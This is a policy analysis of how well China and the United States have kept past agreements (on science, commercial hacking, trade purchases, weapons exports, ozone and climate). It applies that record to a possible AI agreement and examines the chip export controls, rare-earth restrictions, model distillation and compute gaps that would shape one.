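Neither government has announced a nuclear test since it signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, even though the treaty has never entered into force. The record is worse for some agreements that did take effect. China's record is more mixed than some critics claim. It has kept some promises, kept others for a few years, and missed one very public target by a wide margin. ChinaFile mentions critics who accuse Beijing of a long history of dissembling, in areas from military contacts to arms control. In the United States, new presidents have repeatedly abandoned agreements that earlier ones made.

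### Scientific cooperation since 1979

President Jimmy Carter and China's leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It is a framework for joint research and exchanges of scientists, and agencies have made about 70 smaller agreements under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement does not require either side to start any particular project, so it is hard to break.

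American critics still have complaints. China reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. In 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents from joint projects that had brought American business nothing. That count measures who gained from the cooperation and doesn't show whether anyone broke the agreement. Supporters point out that American researchers got access to large pools of patients and long-running health studies.

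Chinese law also contradicted the agreement. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), from a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, explains that the agreement called for the two sides to share the rights to joint inventions fairly. But a Chinese regulation gave the Chinese side the rights to any improvements that researchers in China made to technology. China's science ministry had negotiated the agreement, but the regulation came from the State Council, the country's cabinet, and took precedence. China changed the regulation in 2019, after the United States filed a case at the World Trade Organization.

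The current text may reopen the gap. Its English version makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese version uses a word for lower-level rules, which officials could issue more easily. An AI agreement could have the same problem if the ministry that signs it has no authority over the agency that regulates Chinese AI companies.

The agreement lapsed in August 2024 while the two governments negotiated new terms. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) reported that they renewed it in December for five years, counting from the day it lapsed. It now covers only basic research between government bodies. A State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024)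 notes that the agreement explicitly excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies, which presumably rules out most work on AI.

China IPR argues that leaving out companies was a mistake, because they are often more vulnerable than governments when relations are bad. The agreement has lasted more than 45 years partly because it requires little and the two governments could narrow it instead of ending it.

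### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets and other intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, to help their own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on other governments. Unusually, the two sides negotiated identical wording and each published it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015). They also promised to respond in good time to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and planned to review the responses twice a year. The White House had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies before Xi's visit.

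FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tried to measure the result. The American security company counted 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were working from China or on China's behalf, and 182 of the break-ins affected networks in the United States. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

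FireEye gave the accord little credit for the decline in hacking, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, its first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. Xi was also bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for their own ends. The Strategist, an Australian policy website, suggests that some of the hackers were moonlighting. A writer on the American legal site Lawfare describes the decline as closer to cooperation than coercion, because American exposure of the hackers helped Xi discipline them.

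The accord therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. FireEye's count is an imperfect measure of compliance because it includes every kind of intrusion, while the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. The count would also have fallen if groups had learned to hide better. In the spring of 2016, three Chinese groups still got into the networks of four companies in the semiconductor business, though FireEye did not see them take any data.

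Asia Times reported that in March 2018 the US Trade Representative (USTR), the official in charge of American trade policy, concluded that China was still breaking into US companies' networks to steal commercial secrets, violating the accord. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) found that Chinese activity continued, but at lower volumes than before September 2015, and that most of the known operations against private industry targeted defence contractors or firms that supply computing and communications. Both findings can be right, since the USTR was addressing whether the theft continued and the intelligence officials were addressing how much there was. The USTR was also building a case for tariffs at the time.

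The agreement's wording made a breach hard to prove. *Careful what you wish for*, a 2018 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that plainly broke the terms. It also argued that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to make its role easier to deny. If a contractor steals a navigation system that both an air force and an airline could use, outsiders can rarely tell what the government knew or intended.

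The evidence against China was stronger by the end of 2018. Britain had obtained a similar promise from Beijing in 2015. In December 2018, Britain blamed a Chinese hacking group for a long campaign against companies around the world and concluded that elements of the Chinese government were not upholding the promise, according to the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*. By then the twice-yearly reviews had stopped and a trade war had begun. China probably reduced this kind of theft for a few years, mostly for its own reasons, and became less careful as relations got worse.

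### The Phase One trade deal

Compliance with the purchase commitments in the January 2020 trade deal is much easier to measure. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more from the United States during 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. The total included $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products.

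China fulfilled about 57 percent of its total purchase commitment, and 60 percent of the part for goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who tracked the purchases, said in Semafor's *Failed 2019 US-Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit* that China bought none of the additional $200 billion it had promised. The 57 percent counts all of China's purchases under the deal, while Bown's statement covers only purchases above the 2017 level. In 2017 China bought about $151 billion of the goods and services the deal covered. Two years at that rate would have come to about $302 billion, and the deal raised this to about $502 billion. China bought a little under $290 billion, less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate.

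Bown called the targets "completely unrealistic". The pandemic spread within weeks of the signing, and China was trying to find other suppliers of food and energy. China's State Council Information Office nevertheless claimed in its white paper *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (April 2025) that China had "scrupulously honored" the deal and that the United States had not. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Outlines Positions on US Tariffs, Export Controls in White Paper* (2025), China argued that it could have withdrawn by citing force majeure (events outside its control) and that staying showed its sincerity. The pandemic is a fair excuse for part of the shortfall, but China did not meet the targets by staying in the deal.

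The promises about policy are harder to judge. China agreed not to force foreign companies to hand over technology, but it had always denied doing so, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. If talks failed to settle a dispute within 90 days, either side could take proportionate action, with no neutral judge to decide who was right. The United States waited until October 2025 to open a formal investigation into China's compliance (USTR 2025). China's Ministry of Commerce responded this year that American measures had "violated the spirit of the agreement".

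China met a smaller commitment, made in the autumn of 2025, to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans. The Independent's *China meets initial soybean purchase goal* quoted Bessent as saying in January 2026, "They did everything they said they were going to do." By November China was close to its next soybean target but seemed unlikely to meet a broader farm pledge. Good (2026), in *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*, reported that Beijing had made further purchases depend on tariff cuts that both governments agreed to in September. This condition lets each side blame the other for a delay.

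### Nuclear and missile exports

China made most of its promises on weapons exports in the 1990s, and over time it kept the nuclear ones better than the missile ones.

In the middle of that decade, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, although China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few years earlier. After American protests, China promised in May 1996 not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. The United States did not impose sanctions, because it lacked proof that China's leaders had deliberately approved the sale. The word "knowingly" in the hacking accord created much the same problem of proof.

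In 1997 China promised not to start any new nuclear projects in Iran and dropped a plan to supply a uranium conversion plant. In return it gained access to American reactor technology. The CIA later reported that China appeared to be keeping the promise, though some contacts between Chinese and Iranian organisations raised questions.

China also promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The next year, the United States concluded that China had sent Pakistan parts for the M-11 missile and imposed sanctions. China denied breaking its promise, and the two governments disagreed about whether the missile's range and payload brought it under the guidelines. China made another promise in 1994 and a broader one in November 2000. Less than a year later, the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for helping Pakistan's missile programme.

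China's 2002 export-control rules gave officials a legal basis for stopping such sales, but officials have not stopped all of them. American prosecutors have accused a Chinese businessman, Li Fangwei, of supplying Iran's missile programme for years. It is unclear how hard the Chinese government tried to stop him.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The group's rules forbid most nuclear sales to Pakistan, but China later built more reactors there, saying that an earlier agreement covered them. The United States disagreed but could not stop the construction.

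### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

China never promised to accept nuclear limits alongside the United States and Russia, so its refusal to do so doesn't break an agreement. Its habit of suspending talks is a bigger concern for an AI agreement. American and Chinese officials held rare talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. In July 2024, China suspended discussion of another round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

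China had done much the same in 1992, when it withdrew from talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on arms sales to the Middle East after Washington agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including drug control and climate. Beijing seems to see dialogue that Washington wants as something it can withhold. American leaders sometimes withhold dialogue too. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 after a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States.

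The two defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot the balloon down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. In 2001, before the link existed, US diplomats had struggled for hours to reach a senior Chinese official after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

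Neither country had promised to answer within a fixed time, so the refusal in 2023 broke no rule. Some Chinese strategists distrust crisis lines because they think the lines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast. They may worry less about a line for AI accidents, because such accidents would not involve American ships or aircraft near China. But if officials in Beijing suspected that an accident was really an attack, they might again wait for instructions from their superiors before answering.

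In 2015, the American and Chinese militaries also agreed on rules for encounters between their aircraft. By the Pentagon's count, Chinese aircraft made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China blamed American surveillance flights. The rules covered how pilots should behave when they meet, but did not settle whether the United States should be making those flights.

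Another promise from Xi's 2015 visit resembles the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. At a press conference with Obama, Xi surprised American officials by saying that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. American officials immediately tried to build on the statement, though the Congressional Research Service noted within two weeks that its meaning was unclear. By the end of 2016, satellite pictures showed anti-aircraft guns on several of the islands, and in 2022 the American commander in the region said that China had fully militarised at least three.

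Beijing describes the weapons as defensive equipment on its own territory. Many Americans remember this as a broken promise, which is reasonable given what Xi appeared to offer. But the two governments had not agreed on a text or defined "militarization". Unless they define in writing what human involvement in military decisions means, they could easily have the same argument about AI.

### The ozone treaty and climate cooperation

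The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries, including China, had until 2010 to end production of CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make insulating foam. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped Chinese companies switch to substitutes.

In 2018, American government scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, when they should have been falling. The increase came to roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. A non-governmental group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

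Scientists got better evidence from air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. In 2019 they showed that eastern China accounted for about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese officials, who had at first reported finding only small amounts of illegal production, stepped up inspections and prosecutions. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their level before the increase.

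This is the most encouraging case for a future agreement, although Chinese companies had cheated for years. Foreign scientists could detect the gas without permission to enter China. There is also no evidence that the central government ordered the production, so China could enforce the treaty without giving up a national project.

The record on joint climate work is weaker. In November 2021 the two governments agreed to set up a working group that would meet in the first half of 2022. The group had not started work when China suspended climate talks in August 2022. Xi and Biden agreed in November 2022 to resume the talks, but the group did not start until January 2024. The suspension formally lasted about three months but contributed to a much longer delay.

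### American promises and American presidents

A year after the climate working group began, Trump took office again and ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord. The United States had joined under Obama in 2016, left under Trump in November 2020, and rejoined under Biden three months later. Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The agreement allows members to leave, so the United States did not break its terms. But any country that had planned its policy around American participation would have had to change the plan three times in ten years.

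Beijing has a better reason to complain about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which China helped negotiate. UN inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, which later hit Chinese companies that bought Iranian oil.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to give the US government their safety test results. The order made no commitments to China, but it would have given American officials information they would need to exchange test methods or incident warnings. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A partner counting on such exchanges would have lost part of the basis for them.

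American policy also changes within a presidency. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July and approved the more powerful H200 in December. In January 2026, months after the trade truce, Trump threatened 25 percent tariffs on countries that buy from Iran, which would have included China. In The Independent's report on the soybean purchases, the Iowa agricultural economist Chad Hart wondered whether the truce would still be binding.

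Chinese officials have an older grievance about US arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce these sales, but it has continued them ever since. American officials reply that the reduction always depended on China taking a peaceful approach to Taiwan. Beijing does not accept that condition and regards the fighter sale that led it to leave the talks in 1992 as a clear violation of the communiqué.

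Senate approval of an agreement would only partly reassure China. A ratified treaty is politically harder to abandon, but President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1972. Xi can also break a promise, and he doesn't have to worry about a court or an opposition party. But he will probably still be in office in five years, while Trump's term ends in January 2029.

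Beijing therefore has reason to be careful about giving up anything it could not quickly recover. A Chinese company that delayed a model for two years could not get the time back if the next American president ended the deal. The science agreement did survive from Carter to Biden, and no American president has disowned the Lima statement, but neither document placed much of a burden on the United States.

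### What the cases have in common with an AI agreement

| Promise | Clear terms? | Could outsiders measure it? | Reason at home to comply | Penalty for breaking it | Linked to Taiwan or trade? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science agreement, 1979 | Few firm duties | Hardly | Useful research | None | Affected by technology rivalry | Survives in narrower form |
| China's Iran nuclear pledge, 1997 | Fairly clear | Partly | Access to US reactors | Loss of that access | Linked to nuclear trade | Apparently kept |
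| China's missile export pledges, 1992–2000 | Disputed | Through intelligence | Weak at first | US sanctions | Partly, through Taiwan arms sales | Broken more than once, then partly enforced |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | No duty to answer | The caller knows | Avoiding a clash | None | Often | Unanswered in 2023 |
| Hacking accord, 2015 | Partly | Partly | Control over hackers | Threat of sanctions | Yes, to trade | Less theft, then backsliding |
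| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Weak | Tariffs possible | Yes, to trade | Missed by about 43 percent |
| CFC-11 ban, in force from 2010 | Yes | Yes, from abroad | Control over illegal producers | Exposure and pressure | No | Companies cheated, then emissions fell |
| Climate working group, 2021 | Few firm duties | Yes | Some | None | Yes, to Taiwan | Delayed, later resumed |
| US part in the Iran deal, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Disputed in Washington | Damage to US credibility | No | Abandoned in 2018 |

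Clear terms make violations easier to identify, but they do not ensure compliance. China's purchase targets were set to the nearest $100 million, but it had little reason to meet them because most American tariffs stayed in place after the deal and the United States did not punish the shortfall. China had more reason to keep its promise on Iran because it gained reactor technology in return.

Outside measurement worked best when it exposed activity that Beijing was willing to stop. The foam makers in Shandong embarrassed the government, and some of the hackers may have too. But if China's leaders had themselves ordered a secret frontier AI project, publicity would have to be backed by a penalty large enough to influence them, and the United States has not often managed to impose one on an economy the size of China's.

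Among the AI proposals, the incident channel most resembles the defence telephone link and the 2015 promise to help with cyber incidents. Both governments have reasons to want it, but they have not set a time limit for answering or agreed what happens if nobody answers. They could easily fix some of this by requiring a reply within a few hours and reviewing every call twice a year, as they planned to do for cyber requests. An incident that one side never reported would be much harder to discover than an unanswered call, which the caller would notice at once.

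A ban on helping people make biological weapons would have the same problem with the word "knowingly". If somebody misused an open Chinese model, Beijing could truthfully say it had not supported the crime, so the two governments would do better to promise specific safeguards than good intentions. A limit on training would have the clearest terms if it set a numerical cap on computing power. But it would ask more of both countries than almost anything in the table, and an air-monitoring station in South Korea could not detect a training run.

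China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade of the University of Kansas, is more hopeful. He argues that AI rules could hold where trade measures failed because perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries do the most advanced work, compared with some 50,000 exporters in 2019, and governments can summon the heads of so few laboratories individually. Andrade thinks this opportunity will fade as powerful open models spread.

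The number of companies involved does affect enforcement, since small foam factories were hard to police. But state-owned companies buy much of China's imported energy, grain and aircraft, so Beijing had plenty of control over the Phase One purchases and still fell far short of the agreed amounts. Having only a few laboratories would make it easier for China to keep an AI agreement it wanted to keep, and perhaps also to hide a project it did not want to give up.

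The channel's link to the trade talks makes it vulnerable, and the two governments could separate them now. China has suspended talks on other subjects over much smaller matters than the collapse of a trade truce. The channel would be more likely to work than the defence line was in 2023 if its duty officers handled only AI incidents and had written instructions to answer during a political dispute.

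## What the disputes over chips, models and minerals do to cooperation

The two officials who chair the AI dialogue also run the talks on tariffs and rare earths. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips that China needs, and China restricts exports of minerals that the United States needs for chips, magnets and weapons. These disputes have not stopped the two countries from reaching modest agreements on AI. They would probably matter much more if Washington proposed a limit on computing power (compute), because Beijing would find it hard to tell such a limit from the chip controls it already complains about.

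### How the American controls work

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, was the first big test of this kind of pressure. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign organisations, which meant that anyone supplying it with American technology needed a licence. A year later the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. Huawei's phone business shrank sharply. But in 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and it now leads the country's effort to replace the AI chips of the American company Nvidia.

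In October 2022 Washington began to restrict technology exports to China as a whole. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the new rules covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says they are meant to keep China from using this technology to modernise its armed forces. Exporters can apply for licences, but officials presume they will refuse them for the best chips.

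Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the 2022 threshold. BIS tightened the rules a year later to cover them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries because chips were reaching China through middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

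The Entity List also has a gap, because it names organisations one at a time. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but not its American affiliate Aivres, which could keep buying from Nvidia. iNews24's *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that a Malaysian company imported $4.6 billion of goods from Aivres in a single year, and that many of the chips went on to China. In September 2025 BIS closed the gap by extending each listing to any company at least half owned by listed ones. About six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.

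Trump also loosened the controls on chips. In December 2025 he allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer one of its best, and a rule in January set the conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters may send China at most half as many of these chips as they ship to American customers, and must show that the sales won't make any American buyer wait longer. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a congressional committee released in November.

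### The rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. An Nvidia chip could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. A White House adviser said this summer that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

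The rule that BIS released on 16 November targets this business. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers chips already installed, and data centres that serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

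BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments every month.

The legal basis for barring Chinese companies from renting chips is uncertain, and a court may reject it. BIS used to advise cloud companies that selling computing power as a service was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery.

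The politics behind the rule matter more for the AI dialogue. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed it through. Bessent is therefore asking He Lifeng to cooperate on AI safety while the Treasury cuts off Chinese access to the chips. His counterparts in Beijing probably see this as a contradiction, even if Bessent does not.

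### China's minerals and the truce

China's strongest reply has been to restrict mineral exports. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors. China also refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths. In December 2024, the same month BIS restricted memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, it began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including two used in the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles.

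China imposed its widest controls in October 2025, soon after BIS had extended the Entity List to affiliates. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The United States has long controlled foreign-made chips in the same way, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls and the gallium ban for a year, and in November 2026 it prolonged both suspensions by only two months. Here is where the Chinese measures stand in early December:

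| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | In force |
| Sanctions on certain listed American firms | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
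| Licences for some robots and their software | Due to start on 29 December 2026 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China's export controls remain in place even though it has again extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Ordinary licensing still applies, so Beijing can slow shipments without breaking the truce. Sky News Arabia, citing the Financial Times, reports that Washington says China has not kept its promise to ease the supply of rare earths to American companies.

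More disputes are coming. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article for German investors, reports that China may soon extend its new robot controls to selected AI products. Trump and Xi can renew the truce in Miami, but they will have many other issues to settle there.

### Investigations, refused chips and a domestic industry

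Beijing has also used its regulators against American chip companies. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips after a security review. It opened antitrust investigations of Nvidia in December 2024 and Qualcomm in October 2025. After the Busan meeting, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, so the investigations were partly bargaining tools.

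China's treatment of the H200 is more surprising, because it turned down something Washington was offering. In August 2026 it began to let in H200s under its own case-by-case licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). Those 600,000 chips have 800 times the computing power at which the new American rule starts to apply. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

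Beijing seems to have wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips. In 2024 it set up a third state fund for the chip industry, worth about $47 billion, and it encourages technology companies to buy from domestic suppliers. Chinese chips use more power and cost more to run. But Poe Zhao, founder of Hello China Tech, says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that Nvidia's chips are "no longer the only path" to top-level AI work.

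Chinese companies want American chips more than their government does. When US officials were drafting conditions for the H200 sales, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed them on, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Some buyers in China will also pay smugglers several times the normal price for chips.

### The dispute over distillation

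Chip controls do little to stop distillation, because a developer only needs access to a finished American model's answers. In a September 2026 advisory, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, according to the Los Angeles Times.

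China's Commerce Ministry was right to reply that the practice is common, since developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is that rivals copied companies' work without their permission. The ministry did not address this, but the two governments have no agreed rule on when one company may train on the answers of another's model.

The dispute over distillation gives American companies a reason to hide more of how their models work, which makes it harder to share safety test methods. If ChinaTalk is right that distillation cuts the American lead roughly in half, a promise to stop distilling could also put China another half a year behind. Beijing would see such a promise as a large concession, even though Washington might call it basic honesty.

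In June 2026 Washington also briefly suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. This gave other countries a reason to worry about depending on American AI, and it supports China's case for open models that nobody can switch off from abroad.

### How far behind China is

Published estimates of the gap range from six months to ten years, mostly because they measure different things.

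| What the estimate measures | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of released models | Six to seven months behind | ChinaTalk |
| Quality, counting unreleased American models | Perhaps two months more | ChinaTalk |
| The overall race | Six to nine months behind | David Sacks, June 2026 |
| The overall race | A year to a year and a half behind | Donald Trump, September 2026 |
| Computing power of the whole country | About one seventh of the American total | Estimate cited in The Economist |
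| Computing power of the top laboratories | About one sixteenth of their American rivals' | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei's computing capacity against Nvidia's | 4 percent in 2026, 2 percent in 2027 | Anthropic |
| Chip technology | "Probably many years behind" | Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne |
| Chip technology | About ten years to catch up | Chinese expectation, according to Astral Codex Ten |

The two ratios for computing power can both be right, because one compares whole countries and the other compares only their leading laboratories. Anthropic's figures compare a single Chinese chipmaker with Nvidia and leave out the chips China has imported, smuggled or rented. Several of these sources have an interest in the answer, including Bessent, who was defending the controls.

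ChinaTalk's comparison of models is probably the best guide to what Chinese AI can do today, but it is less useful for judging the scale at which China can use it. Compute determines how many copies of a model can run at once, and therefore how many agents a country can set to work on research or cyberattacks. China could be half a year behind the US in the quality of its models and several years behind in how many copies it can run.

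### Would a freeze look like a trap or a relief?

Beijing's view of a freeze would depend on which of these gaps the freeze preserved. Freezing the number of AI chips would hold China at about one seventh of America's computing power, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to call that a trap.

A ceiling on the size of each training run would treat China better. Both countries would stop at the same level, and China could reach it even with fewer chips. The Americans could still use their extra compute for experiments and running more copies of their models. If the two countries instead agreed not to build models better than today's best, China could spend the first six or seven months catching up, which is the outcome Sacks fears from an American pause.

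Beijing would also compare a freeze with what it expects to happen without one. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, the side with more compute could soon pull away, and a freeze would keep China from falling further behind. Anthropic forecasts that Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, will lose ground, which would give China another reason to want a freeze. But if Beijing expects its own chips to catch up, a freeze would stop it before it could close the gap.

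The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are a clue to which of these Beijing believes. If it feared that the Americans were about to take a permanent lead, it would probably let its companies have the chips, even if that hurt domestic chipmakers. Instead, it has acted as if it has time. Beijing would therefore probably see a limit on the number of chips as a trap at present, though a large American breakthrough could change its mind.

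### The case that controls help an agreement

Supporters of the controls argue that the controls give Washington something to offer and preserve the lead that Amodei's plan for a slowdown depends on.

The second argument holds for a delay of a few months, but not for a much longer one. There is also a military reason to keep the best chips out of China. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October, even though it was on the Entity List.

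Some evidence also supports the first argument. In November 2025 the United States suspended its rule on affiliates and China suspended its newest rare earth controls, so export controls can win concessions from Beijing. But Washington used them to get a concession on minerals. Under the H200 rule, the US government got tariffs and asked China for nothing on AI safety.

China can also put pressure on the United States. The Straits Times says China's mineral controls helped force Washington to back down in last year's trade war. If American negotiators offered chips in exchange for a limit on AI, China could offer rare earths for the chips instead.

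H200s are no longer worth much as a concession because China does not want many of them. Nvidia's newest chips might be worth more, as might access to data centres abroad, judging by the anger in Beijing over the November rule. BIS will decide on licences for those data centres case by case. In principle it could approve Chinese customers who agreed to report large training runs, which would link access to compute with safety more directly than anything either government has proposed.

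Few Americans want to make such a trade, however, so chip controls are not much use in a negotiation, though they may be valuable for other reasons. Even Sheehan and McGuire, who favour talks with China, want to keep chips out of them. Many members of the next Congress will want stricter controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats are signalling a hard push on chip exports when the new Congress meets in January.

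### The case that controls get in the way

Critics say the controls make safety proposals look like another way of holding China back. In a Los Angeles Times report in September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said each country wants to be sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. She then asked what cooperation on frontier safety could mean while Washington withholds the compute that frontier AI needs.

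Her question is fairly easy to answer for the lighter commitments, because the two countries can warn each other of incidents or screen orders for synthetic DNA without China getting more chips. It is much harder to answer for a cap on compute, which would limit China's computing power by agreement, as the United States already tries to do by regulation. Even if an American negotiator sincerely explained that the cap was meant to prevent loss of control, Beijing would still notice that it had the same effect as the export controls.

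Chinese officials describe the controls as a breach of what the two presidents agreed. The Commerce Ministry said the November rule departed from the leaders' "important consensus", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Neither government has published a promise by Trump to leave the controls alone, so the complaint may be little more than a negotiating position. Still, it shows how a dispute over chips can become a dispute over whether the United States keeps its promises.

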